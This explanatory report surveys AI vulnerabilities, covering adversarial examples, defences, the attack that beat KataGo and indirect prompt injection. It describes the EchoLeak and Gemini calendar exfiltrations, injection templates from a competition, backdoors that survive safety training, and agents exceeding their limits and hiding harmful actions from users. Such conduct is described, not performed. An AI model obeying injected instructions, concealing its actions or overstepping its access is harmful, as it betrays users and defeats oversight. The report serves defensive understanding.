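# Novel and unresolved vulnerabilities of AI systems, and the incidents they can cause

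## What a vulnerability in an AI system is, and why many have no patch

A vulnerability in an AI system is a weakness that an attacker can exploit or that ordinary circumstances can set off. AI systems share many weaknesses with other software, and vendors repair those in the usual way. They also have weaknesses of their own, because a training procedure derives a model's behaviour from data instead of a programmer writing it rule by rule. As early as 2006, researchers showed that an attacker could corrupt the data from which a program learned to recognise computer worms. Since about 2023, developers have connected language models to mailboxes, databases and command lines, so an error in a model's output can now become an action.

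### Models, prompts and agents

A large language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed arithmetic procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training starts with random weights. It takes a passage, computes the probability *p* that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and shifts each weight slightly to lower the loss, −log *p*. It then repeats this many times. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers commonly collect this much text from the open internet.

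This first stage produces a model that continues text. To make it answer requests, developers train it further on sample answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to score answers according to those preferences, and adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. A model's refusals of dangerous requests come largely from these later stages, which use far less data than the first.

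A prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. In a commercial product, it usually starts with the developer's instructions, followed by the user's request and any documents the program has fetched. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. For example, when a user asks an email assistant to summarize the day's messages, the program sends the model this request along with a list of tools, which are functions such as "read inbox" or "send message". The model's output names a tool, and the program runs it, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a finished answer. Once the program has read the inbox, the prompt contains the user's request and the text of strangers' messages in the same sequence of tokens.

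### Vulnerabilities, exploits and incidents

Suppose a stranger sends the user a message containing a line that tells the assistant to forward all password-reset emails to the stranger's address. The model may treat the line as an instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The vulnerability is that the model does not reliably distinguish what its user wants from what a document contains, and the exploit is the stranger's message. If the assistant forwards the emails and the stranger takes over an account, that is a security incident, an event in which an attacker uses a vulnerability to harm a system, its operator or its users.

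Harm can also occur without an attacker. Suppose the user asks the assistant to clear out old newsletters, and it deletes a signed contract along with them. This is a safety incident, because the AI system itself causes the harm. The weakness is that the assistant can permanently delete mail without asking. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both cases. It defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger, and its entry for *threat source* includes situations that trigger a weakness by accident.

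CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines a vulnerability more broadly. Its entry *Vulnerability* covers any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a security policy, even an unwritten one. The cause may be a design decision or an unexpected interaction between systems. This definition fits the mail assistant, whose program may contain no coding errors.

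Security and safety incidents overlap. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on incident reporting that draws on 23 experts, defines security as protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system. The forwarding of the password emails was both a security and a safety incident, because the attacker did the harm through the assistant's own action. The same paper mentions recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for a potential danger. By that definition, the stranger's message is only a hazard until the assistant acts on it.

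### Why there is no faulty line to correct

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software compares the code with what it should do, finds the lines responsible, changes them, and reruns the old tests to check whether anything else broke. Each of these steps is harder with a trained model, and some are impossible.

Nobody has a full specification to compare the model with. The assistant's developers supplied examples and preferences, and training generalised from these in ways they did not choose. Nor can the developers check every possible input, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of twenty tokens. Ordinary programs also accept endless inputs, but a programmer can read the code and reason about whole classes of them at once, for instance to show that a length check rejects everything above a certain size. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms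 secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

The assistant's readiness to follow a stranger's instruction is also hard to repair, because it arises from many weights acting together rather than from a line of code. The same weights make the assistant good at following its user. Researchers have traced some behaviours to particular parts of a network, but an organisation that downloads a model may be unable to audit its weights the way it could audit open-source code.

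Developers can retrain the model on examples of the attack and the right response. This usually makes failures on similar inputs rarer, but it also changes the model in other ways. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised to withstand attacks may become less accurate and less fair, and that no setting may be best for all three. Retraining also does not reliably remove a flaw. Researchers have found that backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only on a chosen trigger, can persist through both fine-tuning and safety training. An attacker can also prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when someone rounds its weights to fewer digits, a common way to run models on cheaper hardware.

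Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that suggests better training may not close the gap. If a model has any probability above zero of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompts will trigger it, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves the model open to attack. The result does not imply that an attacker can find such a prompt easily, and a developer who finds and blocks the obvious ones may make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, would offer a stronger guarantee. But it is expensive even in avionics and cryptography, where engineers have long used it, and researchers have yet to scale it to today's large models.

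### Flaws with a fix, flaws without one, and flaws nobody has found

The mail assistant can illustrate all three. Suppose its program displays pictures in the model's answers by fetching them from any web address the answer contains. An attacker who can influence the answer can get the model to write private text into an address on the attacker's server, and the program sends that text to the server when it fetches the picture. A developer can fix this flaw by changing the display code so that it no longer fetches pictures from unknown addresses, which closes that route for everyone who installs the update. The public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which numbers known flaws so that others can track and repair them, has entries for AI agents too. Pustozerova and colleagues list several, including EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and a flaw in the programming assistant GitHub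 Copilot (CVE-2025-53773).

Patching the display code does not change the model. It may still act on the stranger's line, and the stranger can look for another way to get the text out. The mechanism of this flaw is known, but there is no complete fix. Defences lower the risk, but Vassilev and colleagues state that current ones do not fully protect against every attack technique. They suggest that designers assume the model will sometimes produce harmful output and build the rest of the system accordingly. For the assistant, this could mean requiring the user to approve every message to a new address. That would be somewhat less convenient and would not remove the vulnerability, but it would limit what an attacker can achieve. When people call this sort of flaw unpatchable, they mean that it can't be patched in the model. The system around the model may still be reasonably safe, depending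 on what the model can access.

AI systems also have flaws that nobody has found yet. Their number can't be known, but there are good reasons to think it is not small. New defences often look strong but quickly fail against attacks their designers did not foresee. Tests can miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find. Agents make testing harder because they combine tools, data sources and other agents while they run. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing. It becomes clear whether there is anything to patch only after someone finds the flaw.

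### What attackers can reach, and the classes of attack

How much a flaw matters depends partly on what an attacker needs to exploit it. Vassilev and colleagues treat the attacker's knowledge and control separately. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights and defences. Researchers study this case because it is the worst one, and it covers adaptive attackers, who know a defence and change their attack to defeat it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker may know a model's architecture but not its weights.

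Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it from white-box methods. Attackers can develop a harmful string of text on a model with public weights and then try it on a closed one, and researchers have shown that some of these strings work on the closed model too.

Control means what the attacker can change. An attacker may be able to alter the weights if the developer has published them or sells customers a service for training them further. Another may control only part of the training data. A third may control some of the data the system reads while it runs, which is the worrying case for the mail assistant. The stranger in the example can do this with just a working mail address for the user, without an account with the assistant's maker or any knowledge of its model.

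NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., March 2025) sorts attacks by these kinds of access and by the attacker's goal. NIST still listed this edition in workshop slides in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). An attacker may aim to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong or hostile results, extract private information or, for systems that generate text or images, get past restrictions on their use. The taxonomy treats these generative systems separately from predictive ones such as spam filters, but the main classes of attack fit in one table, whose last column applies each class to the mail assistant.

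| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Access it takes | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a predictive model gets it wrong | Control of the input, sometimes with many queries | A reworded scam passes the spam filter |
| Poisoning | Plants material in training data, or passes on a doctored model | Part of the training data, or the weights | A chosen phrase makes the assistant draft bad advice |
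| Privacy attacks | Recovers training data or details of the model from its answers | Usually queries | The assistant repeats a stranger's phone number from its training text |
| Direct prompting, including jailbreaks | Writes requests that defeat the developer's restrictions | Queries, as the user | A user obtains a phishing letter that the model should refuse to write |
| Indirect prompt injection | Places instructions in content that the model will read | Control of that content | The stranger's mail makes the assistant forward other mail |

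By design, the taxonomy excludes conventional attacks on the servers and software around a model, which other catalogues cover, and failures that occur without an adversary, such as the deleted contract.

Criminals do not necessarily use every attack in the taxonomy. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the literature on AI security is large, but relatively few incidents have been documented in operation. According to the studies they cite, attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable than attacks optimised against a particular model. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, however, when far fewer agents had access to anything worth stealing. Some attacks on AI systems, such as an email with one hostile sentence in it, also cost about as little as phishing. Pustozerova and colleagues see both attacks on AI systems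 and the resulting incidents increasing.

### Where researchers have looked

In early 2025 Vassilev and colleagues gave the security of agents only a short section and said research on it was still in its early stages. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) have since surveyed that research in a preprint, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. They searched six databases, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, 62 of them from 2025.

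A review of 85 papers divides an agent into four layers and sorts 13 types of vulnerability among them. The perception layer takes in requests, documents and tool results. The "brain" layer plans and decides. The action layer runs the tools, and the interaction layer handles exchanges with other agents, shared memory and the surroundings. Of the 85 papers, 56 deal with perception, 35 with the brain layer, 24 with interaction and only 4 with action, though a paper can count in more than one layer. The review also counts 47 papers mainly about attacks and 12 mainly about defences.

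The ratio is less exact than it looks. Elsewhere in the review, Hossain and colleagues count 17 defence studies by including five that deal only with limiting damage, which would lower the ratio to about 2.8. In another place they compare 52 attacks with 10 detection methods. Attacks outnumber defences in every count, and they offer two believable reasons: a new attack is easier to publish than a modest improvement to a defence, and a researcher can often test an attack through a model's public interface, whereas testing a defence requires a working agent with tools.

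The fourteen-fold gap needs careful interpretation because Hossain and colleagues assign each vulnerability to the layer where it arises. A study of the stranger's mail would count under perception, even though the damage comes through the "send message" tool. Researchers seldom make misuse of tools their main subject, but it has the highest count, 54, in a separate tally of how often each type of vulnerability comes up.

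The review attributes the gap to convenience and argues that it does not match the real risk, since an action can be irreversible in a way that a misread input is not. That is plausible, but the review rated severity from the worst cases described in the literature rather than from measured harm in deployed systems. Its more specific findings are harder to attribute to the counting method. Only three of the 85 papers concentrate on agents that write and execute code, and the review found no dedicated method for detecting sandbox escape, in which such code breaks out of its isolated environment.

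## Small changes to an input that make a model fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. To a model, a photograph is a list *x* of brightness values. If a classifier *C* labels the photograph correctly, the altered version *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example when

*C*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *C*(*x*) and ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest size allowed. Researchers mostly measure size with either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cameras usually store brightness in 256 steps, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value by up to eight steps. The limit is a rough substitute for the condition that a person would still see the same thing.

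### Why small changes have large effects

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that small changes to an input can fool neural networks because the networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. For example, a linear model might read a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, multiply each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight, add up the results and answer "cat" if the total score is above zero. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, and an attacker raises the brightness by 0.02 wherever the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.02 wherever the weight is negative. The score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, so a picture that scored −1 now scores 1. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability of "cat" goes from 27% to 73%.

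Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, they typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as an attacker's changes. A model can therefore cope well with noise and still fail against an attacker who knows whether to raise or lower each pixel. Adding pixels increases the attack's total effect, even though no single pixel changes by more than *ε*.

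The gradient of a neural network's loss *L* shows how the loss responds to each pixel, even though the network has no single weight per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each image by *δ* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*), which takes one gradient calculation per image. On handwritten digits with *ε* = 0.25, one of their networks got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On photographs, a change of 0.007 per value was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time.

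The success of such a crude method supports the linear explanation, but later measurements count against its strict form. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along the straight line from an image to its altered version. The two images lay in different linear regions, whereas the strict explanation would put them in the same one, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. But a function made of many linear pieces can still rise fairly steadily along a line, which may be enough for the one-step attack to work.

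An image altered to defeat one network often defeats others trained separately, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity explains this too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that the networks have all learned the same fragile but informative patterns. The paper defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, adjusted to have a mean of zero. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed *δ* for each input. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, so a model also learns features that an attacker can reverse.

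In their main experiment, they altered ordinary photographs slightly until a standard model misclassified each one, then labelled each photograph with the class the model had chosen. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", so to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new model trained on this set reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the small alterations must have carried real information about the classes in the new labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

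Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features a robust model uses, and found that ordinary training on these images produced some robustness. However, when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, accuracy under attack was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a model trained directly on attacks. They conclude that fragile features remain in the rebuilt images.

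They also argue that some adversarial examples use no features of the data and are blind spots in one particular set of weights. To distinguish these from examples that do use features, they trained four more copies of each model from different random starting weights. If an altered image also changes the copies' answers, it has probably affected a feature that they share. Weak attacks often hit blind spots, while stronger ones mostly changed shared features. When the team flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured images built to exploit blind spots, about 86% went back to the correct label, whereas about 95% of images from a standard attack kept the false one. Both explanations seem to be partly right. The difference matters for defence because a developer can remove a blind spot without losing anything, but a model that ignores fragile features loses information that helps it on ordinary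 inputs.

### Training on attacks, and what it costs

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, changes what training minimises:

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

where *θ* stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the training data. For each batch of images, the training program first searches for the alterations that raise the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered images, and repeats this with the next batch. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so the program usually takes several small gradient steps. With ten such steps, training costs roughly eleven times as much as usual.

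Even the one-step version cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the search for alterations during training is approximate, and a better search may find some that it missed. Many published defences have failed this way.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests its entries with a fixed set of four strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best model classifies about 93.6% of images correctly without an attack, but 75.28% when attackers can make changes that people barely notice (an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255). On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best figures are 78.80% without an attack and 62.12% under attack, with a smaller limit of 4/255. The newest entries date from 2024, so better models may exist outside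 the leaderboard.

Bunzel also measured how much accuracy models lose on ordinary images when they are trained for this robustness. Where he could find a normally trained model with exactly the same architecture, the adversarially trained models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. The gaps were larger, up to 29.5 points, against the best normally trained model of any kind, but those partly reflect better architectures. One adversarially trained ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart, though the comparison slightly favours it because Bunzel took the counterpart's accuracy from its original training recipe rather than a later, improved one.

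### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for attacks with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to the input, many thousands of times. The smoothed classifier answers with the class that comes up most often. Suppose that class comes up with a probability of at least *p*A, and every other class with a probability of at most *p*B. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below

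*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof works because changing the input only moves the cloud of noisy copies, and after a small move the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. In the worst case, a change of size *r* lowers the leading class's probability from *p*A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *r*/*σ*). In the example, this reaches one half at *r* = 0.64, so no smaller change can make another class the leading one. The program estimates *p*A from samples, so the guarantee has a small, chosen probability of error.

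A radius of 0.64 covers only small changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each by less than half a brightness step. A sticker covering 50 by 50 pixels that changes every value under it by 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of about 43, far outside the guarantee. Rotating the picture slightly can also exceed the radius, even though people would still see the same picture. More noise widens the radius but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers *p*A. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer against changes smaller than 0.5 for 49% of the test images.

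### Stickers, screens and robots

Attackers in the physical world can't adjust individual pixels, so they often use stickers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. The researchers had trained this classifier themselves, and it did not control the car. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab ran a controlled experiment on a commercially available Tesla and reported that a few small stickers on the road made its lane-keeping system steer towards the oncoming lane.

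*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) tested small input changes on models that turn camera images and spoken or written commands into robot movements. A small coloured patch in the camera's view lowered success on some simulated tasks to zero. The team also tested the patch physically in a laboratory.

Small changes to an image can control what a language model writes if the model accepts images as input. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, optimised such changes so that LLaVA, a model with public weights, produced text of the attacker's choice or leaked text from its prompt. Each type of attack succeeded in more than 80% of test cases. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*, used the same principle against agents that operate a computer by looking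 at screenshots. They hid the changes in an image such as a desktop background. When the altered image appeared in a screenshot, the agent's model produced a harmful command, which the agent carried out. Both teams worked in test environments and used the models' weights to compute the changes. An attacker without access to a product's weights would have to compute the changes on another model and rely on them transferring.

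### How a weak program beat the strongest Go player

In the board game Go, an attacker can defeat a program using only legal moves. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and capture groups by surrounding them. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, is even stronger (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). Professionals and enthusiasts practised with KataGo for years without anyone publicly exploiting the weaknesses that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

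KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search program then examines possible continuations. How well KataGo plays depends largely on the number of search steps, called "visits", it takes per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo and learn slowly, so the team first trained it against earlier, weaker versions. They switched to stronger versions as the attacker's win rate rose, and later increased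 how much KataGo searched.

The first attacker used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The team added a rule that prevented such passes, and this attacker then lost every game. They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program. It used about 14% of KataGo's training compute and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

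The attacker places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and lost to a novice on the research team.

People could copy the method because it is a plan rather than an exact sequence of moves, and because KataGo reacts late enough to leave plenty of time to carry it out. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a strong KataGo-based program without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The paper calls him a Go expert, while Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank. Mezha.Media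 quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Other players have since used it against several more Go programs.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023 at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small local areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New attackers beat all three defences, as the table shows.

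| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones and can't legally recapture | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A variant of the ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on further attacks | A larger, longer ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
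| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that training a defence against any fixed attack took little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

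In Go, playing well and resisting attacks don't fundamentally conflict, so a trade-off between accuracy and robustness doesn't explain these failures. Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program then plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

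## Instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads

A few ordinary sentences in an email, web page or calendar entry may be enough to misdirect a language model that reads them. The attacker does not need the model's weights or a computed pattern of pixels. Security researchers have called this kind of attack prompt injection since 2022, and the stranger's line to the mail assistant was an example.

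### How a stranger's text becomes an action

When a user asks an assistant whether any of today's mail is urgent, the prompt holds a stranger's email in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's and user's instructions. Special marker tokens show where each piece begins, and developers train models to prioritize developer and user instructions over text that a tool returns. But the markers influence the model's predictions in the same way as other tokens, and nothing in the model's computation prevents a sentence in an email from having a stronger influence.

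If a stranger's email contains an instruction, the model's most probable continuation may be a tool call that follows it, such as one that sends mail to the stranger's address. This call has the same form as one the user wanted, so the program runs it with the user's permissions. The model may then write a good summary of the day's mail that leaves out the message it sent.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) showed that this kind of attack could work against a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail and their company's files. Aim Security, which published the flaw in June 2025, started with an email that read like ordinary business text but contained instructions. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot's search function then retrieved the email and internal documents and placed them in the same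 prompt. The model followed the instructions, took confidential details from the other documents and wrote them into the web address of an image in its answer. As in the mail assistant's picture flaw, the program sent the details out by fetching the image, and the employee did not have to click on anything.

Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected instructions and a filter for outside links, but the attack got past both. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published it, and said no customers had been affected.

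EchoLeak got the data out through the display of an image, while a flaw in Google's assistant Gemini, which The Hacker News reported in January 2026, allowed data to be taken out through a tool call. Researchers at Miggo Security sent their target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked Gemini about the day's schedule, Gemini read the description, summarised the user's private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. It then gave the user a harmless reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could read the summary in the new event. Gemini is supposed to be able to read a calendar and create events, but combining the two on a stranger's instructions caused the harm. Google has since dealt with the flaw.

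Companies, not just criminals, can also write such instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a developer's ordinary queries to the Chinese cloud provider began to return error messages addressed to his AI agent, with requests for his login name, his public IP address, the agent's task and its instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent supplied the data. The developer's checks on one machine indicated that the messages came from the provider's servers. Verifying a text's source is therefore not enough to decide whether an agent should obey it.

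### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, a language for querying databases. Suppose a website builds the command "find the customer named ___" by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a name, a closing quotation mark and another command, such as one that deletes the customer list, can make the database run that command too. This attack, called SQL injection, has a reliable remedy. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the slot, so the text can't become part of the command.

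A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), based his argument on this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions, marking which text is data and scanning for attacks all impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

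David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy" instead, a security term for a program that someone with lower privileges can trick into using its higher ones. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

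The argument shows that a model comes without a guarantee, but not how often the model will fail. A system without a guarantee can still fail very rarely. For example, people accept the usual computer test for whether a large number is prime, even though it can give a wrong answer, because each repetition makes an error at least four times less likely and forty repetitions push the probability below one in 10^24.

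The prime test's bound, though, holds for every number, including one that an attacker picks to cause trouble, because the randomness comes from the test itself. No language model has this advantage. A model's failure rate is an average over some collection of attacks, and an attacker can try others. KataGo beat nearly everyone for years, but that record didn't predict how it would fare against an opponent who built rings. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues similarly broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one.

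So the missing boundary makes a low enough failure rate hard to demonstrate, though not impossible to achieve. What counts as low enough also depends on how many tries attackers get and how much harm a successful attack does. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a stranger who sends one message to each of 100,000 assistants can expect 100 successes. That rate might be tolerable for assistants that can only summarise public web pages, but it would not be for assistants that can make payments.

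### What 272,000 attempts found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates from a public competition. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

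In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls part of a marketing message in the inbox. The participant tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attempt generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the answer.

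Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of all attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model also kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

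Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, whereas none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who breaks the most resistant model may therefore have a method for breaking many. One template, which presented the whole task as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes in wording. The most successful broader strategy, inserting text that imitates the model's own reasoning, had a success rate of 4.3%.

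Models' scores on a difficult science test, used as a measure of general ability, correlated only weakly with their resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how each developer trains its models.

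Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than a real attacker usually knows. The paper therefore calls its rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates divide successes by all attempts, including those of beginners and early drafts of attacks that later worked. A skilled attacker with a finished method could succeed much more often per attempt. The rates also exclude cases in which the agent did the harm but mentioned it, because attacks had to stay hidden. On the other hand, the rates may have been raised because the organisers had asked developers to switch off any extra filters around the models, and because most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that appeared to help Kimi K2 slightly. The competition is better evidence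 for the ranking of the models and their shared weaknesses than for how often attacks succeed in daily use.

### Lower rates in 2026

By the middle of 2026, developers were reporting much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results from the company's own tests of agents in three settings. Anthropic tested the model alone and then with a "probe" that inspects each tool result for injected instructions. In the browser tests, it also added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. It sells the probe and classifier together as "auto mode". The figures below are for Opus 5 with step-by-step reasoning.

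| Setting | Tries per scenario | Successful tries, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful tries, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
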